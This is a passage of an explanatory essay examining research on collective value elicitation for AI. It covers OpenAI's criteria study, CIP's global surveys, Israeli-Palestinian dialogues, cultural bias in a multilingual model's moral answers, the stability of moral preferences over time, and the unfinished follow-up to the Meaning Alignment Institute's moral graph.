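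The researchers also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request, out of an average of 15. One request came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One criterion on the short list is that the model should use a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. Another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would consider that affirmation an opinion, so the two criteria look compatible only to people who already accept the second. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

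They then tested whether the criteria predicted other people's preferences by asking 297 newcomers from 31 countries to rank new replies. When two replies had different scores on the criteria, the newcomers preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, about as often as the original participants did. This is modest evidence that the criteria apply beyond the people who wrote them. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it on about three quarters of the pairs. Averaging removes individual disagreements, which can make a group's ranking easier to predict than its members' rankings.

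For its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, CIP, Anthropic's partner in the constitution exercise, consulted a wider range of people about AI, holding seven online rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. They agreed most about children. While 80.7% saw AI as a valuable educational tool, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1% wanted to actively discourage such attachment. They were more divided about adults, with 54% accepting AI companions for lonely people and 17% accepting AI romantic partners.

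These percentages combine all the countries, so 54% could mean that every country is split almost evenly, or that most people accept AI companions in half the countries and don't in the other half. CIP describes one round as a stratified sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country, which is too few to compare individual countries. The questions were also about the use of AI and trust in it, not the values behind people's answers. Someone who fears that a child will depend on a chatbot may be worried about loneliness, obedience to parents or the company's access to the child.

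*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that measured agreement separately on two sides of a war. In 2024, about 138 people from civil society groups took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They produced joint statements with the help of language models, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with each statement.

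Counting each side separately avoids the problem with CIP's combined figures, and finding any common text at that time was an achievement. But the participants already worked for peace, so they probably had more in common than Israelis and Palestinians in general. The process also favoured statements that both sides supported, so the 84% doesn't show how much the participants disagreed about everything else.

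### When one model writes for every country

If the same model writes every values card or group statement, its own moral outlook could make people from different countries seem more alike. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, measured that outlook in GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the GPT-4 generation. They used questions from two large international surveys in which people rate whether acts such as taking a bribe or having an abortion can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model each question in the languages the surveys used in each country, and compared its answers with those of people living there.

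The model's answers varied between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western countries and the rest of the world were generally smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

| Subject | How the model's answers compared with the surveys |
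|---|---|
| Bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims | Near-total condemnation in every language, with little of the variation found among people |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex | Less variation, with answers clustered around the range typical of Western countries |
| The death penalty, suicide and prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West, with no consistent shift for Western countries |
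| Political violence | More variation between countries than in the surveys |

The paper is unclear about the direction of the shift in the second row. It describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, which is hard to reconcile with answers in the Western range. But the reduction in variation holds in either case, and it affects abortion, one of the three subjects in the moral-graph trial.

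Vicario and colleagues asked the model for its own judgement. A model that writes a values card also has the participant's words to work from, so its cards should preserve more of the differences between countries. The model's own judgement probably matters more in a transition story, because the model decides which value the narrator outgrows. A story generator that favoured Western views on abortion could offer voters in Jordan and Australia the same change, presented as a gain in wisdom. Voters in both countries might accept it without ever being offered the opposite change.

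Researchers could test the cards by having models from different developers produce them from the same set of interviews, drawn from several countries. If one model gave a Jordanian and an Australian the same card and another gave them different cards, their apparent agreement would depend on the choice of model.

Giving participants deliberately different options would also help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a survey of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each everyday request, such as one for story ideas, came with four replies written to vary along one dimension, such as from traditional to secular values. An international moral graph could use cards written the same way, so that voters who disagreed would have different options to choose between.

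### The same choice two weeks later

People don't always agree with their own earlier moral judgements. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients reappeared in every session, in a different order. In one pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited longer and would be able to work more afterwards. Participants chose the first patient 63% of the time.

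Participants departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs like this one, but no more than 1% of the time in the second study on pairs where nearly everyone chose the same patient. Accidental selections can't explain the difference, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they changed fewer than 2% of them.

These figures measure how often a person departs from their most common answer, so they understate how often any two of that person's answers differ. For the pair described above, the published averages imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person would conflict about a fifth of the time.

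In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. For each session, the researchers also worked out which facts about the patients best explained a person's choices. These explanations differed more when the sessions were further apart.

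Some participants relied on fewer facts over time, while others changed with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. But it is hard to tell from the choices alone what caused a change. Someone who stops considering a patient's criminal record may have decided that it shouldn't affect medical care, or may have grown tired of reading past the first few lines after 180 comparisons.

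Unstable answers would usually make agreement look weaker than it is. Let *p* be the share of voters whose settled judgement is yes, and *e* the chance that a voter gives the opposite of their settled judgement on the day. The observed share of yes votes is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If *p* is 80% and *e* is 15%, researchers would see only 71%. So random changes can't explain large majorities in the moral graph, and the true majorities might be larger than the reported ones.

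They could still make individual arrows unreliable. Suppose 15 people vote on a transition story, and each has a 20% chance of answering differently a few weeks later. An arrow with nine yes votes would lose its majority about 27% of the time, and one with twelve would lose it less than 5% of the time.

Judgements about which of two values is wiser need retesting even more than choices between kidney patients do, because participants voted just after reading a persuasive story. In a retest a few weeks later, the same participants would vote on the two value cards without the story, and so would new voters who had never read it.

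Researchers should also count changes in each direction. If 20 people moved from yes to no and 20 from no to yes, that would look like noise. If 35 moved from no to yes and only five from yes to no, something would have shifted their judgement towards yes, and a third vote could show whether the shift lasted. Even a lasting shift needn't come from reflection, since the Hong Kong chatbot still influenced moral ratings after two weeks.

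None of these projects has published such a retest. OpenAI came closest to having the right participants, since 685 people from its consultation returned for the follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues and saw requests they had seen before. But the follow-up showed each request with its most popular original reply and two new versions of that reply, so nobody judged the same pair of replies twice.

CIP repeated some questions. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that, in three rounds between March and August 2025, people consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The overall result was stable, though individuals may have changed their minds between rounds.

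### The moral graph since the American trial

After the 2023 trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger moral graph with participants from more countries, which would have tested whether the agreement extended beyond Americans. It also planned to fine-tune a model on that graph, meaning to train it further to follow the winning values. Participants could then have judged how a chatbot behaved when it followed their values.

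By December 2025, the team had published neither. In a paper that month, Edelman and colleagues use Moral Graph Elicitation as a case study but give results only from the American trial. They write that the winning values "could then be used" to generate or select replies to the girl considering an abortion, and add in a footnote that this step isn't part of the method. They list as an open question whether the method can "scale to capture collective values across larger, more diverse populations". They also ask whether values collected in this form can reliably guide an AI system in ways that users would endorse. A fine-tuned model would have helped to answer that second question.

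The paper also describes the original result more broadly than the trial supports. It reports that 89% of the Americans agreed that the process and the output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. But participants answered survey questions about where their own card was placed and whether they felt represented, not about the whole graph or a chatbot's replies.

Since the trial, Edelman and colleagues have widened their interests to include AI negotiators, markets that reward companies for improving their customers' lives, and regulators that can act as fast as AI. The missing results may reflect a change of priorities or a lack of money, and are not evidence that the method failed abroad. No larger graph or fine-tuned model appears to have come out in 2026, so the evidence that people agree on which values are wiser still comes from 500 Americans who voted once, in 2023.
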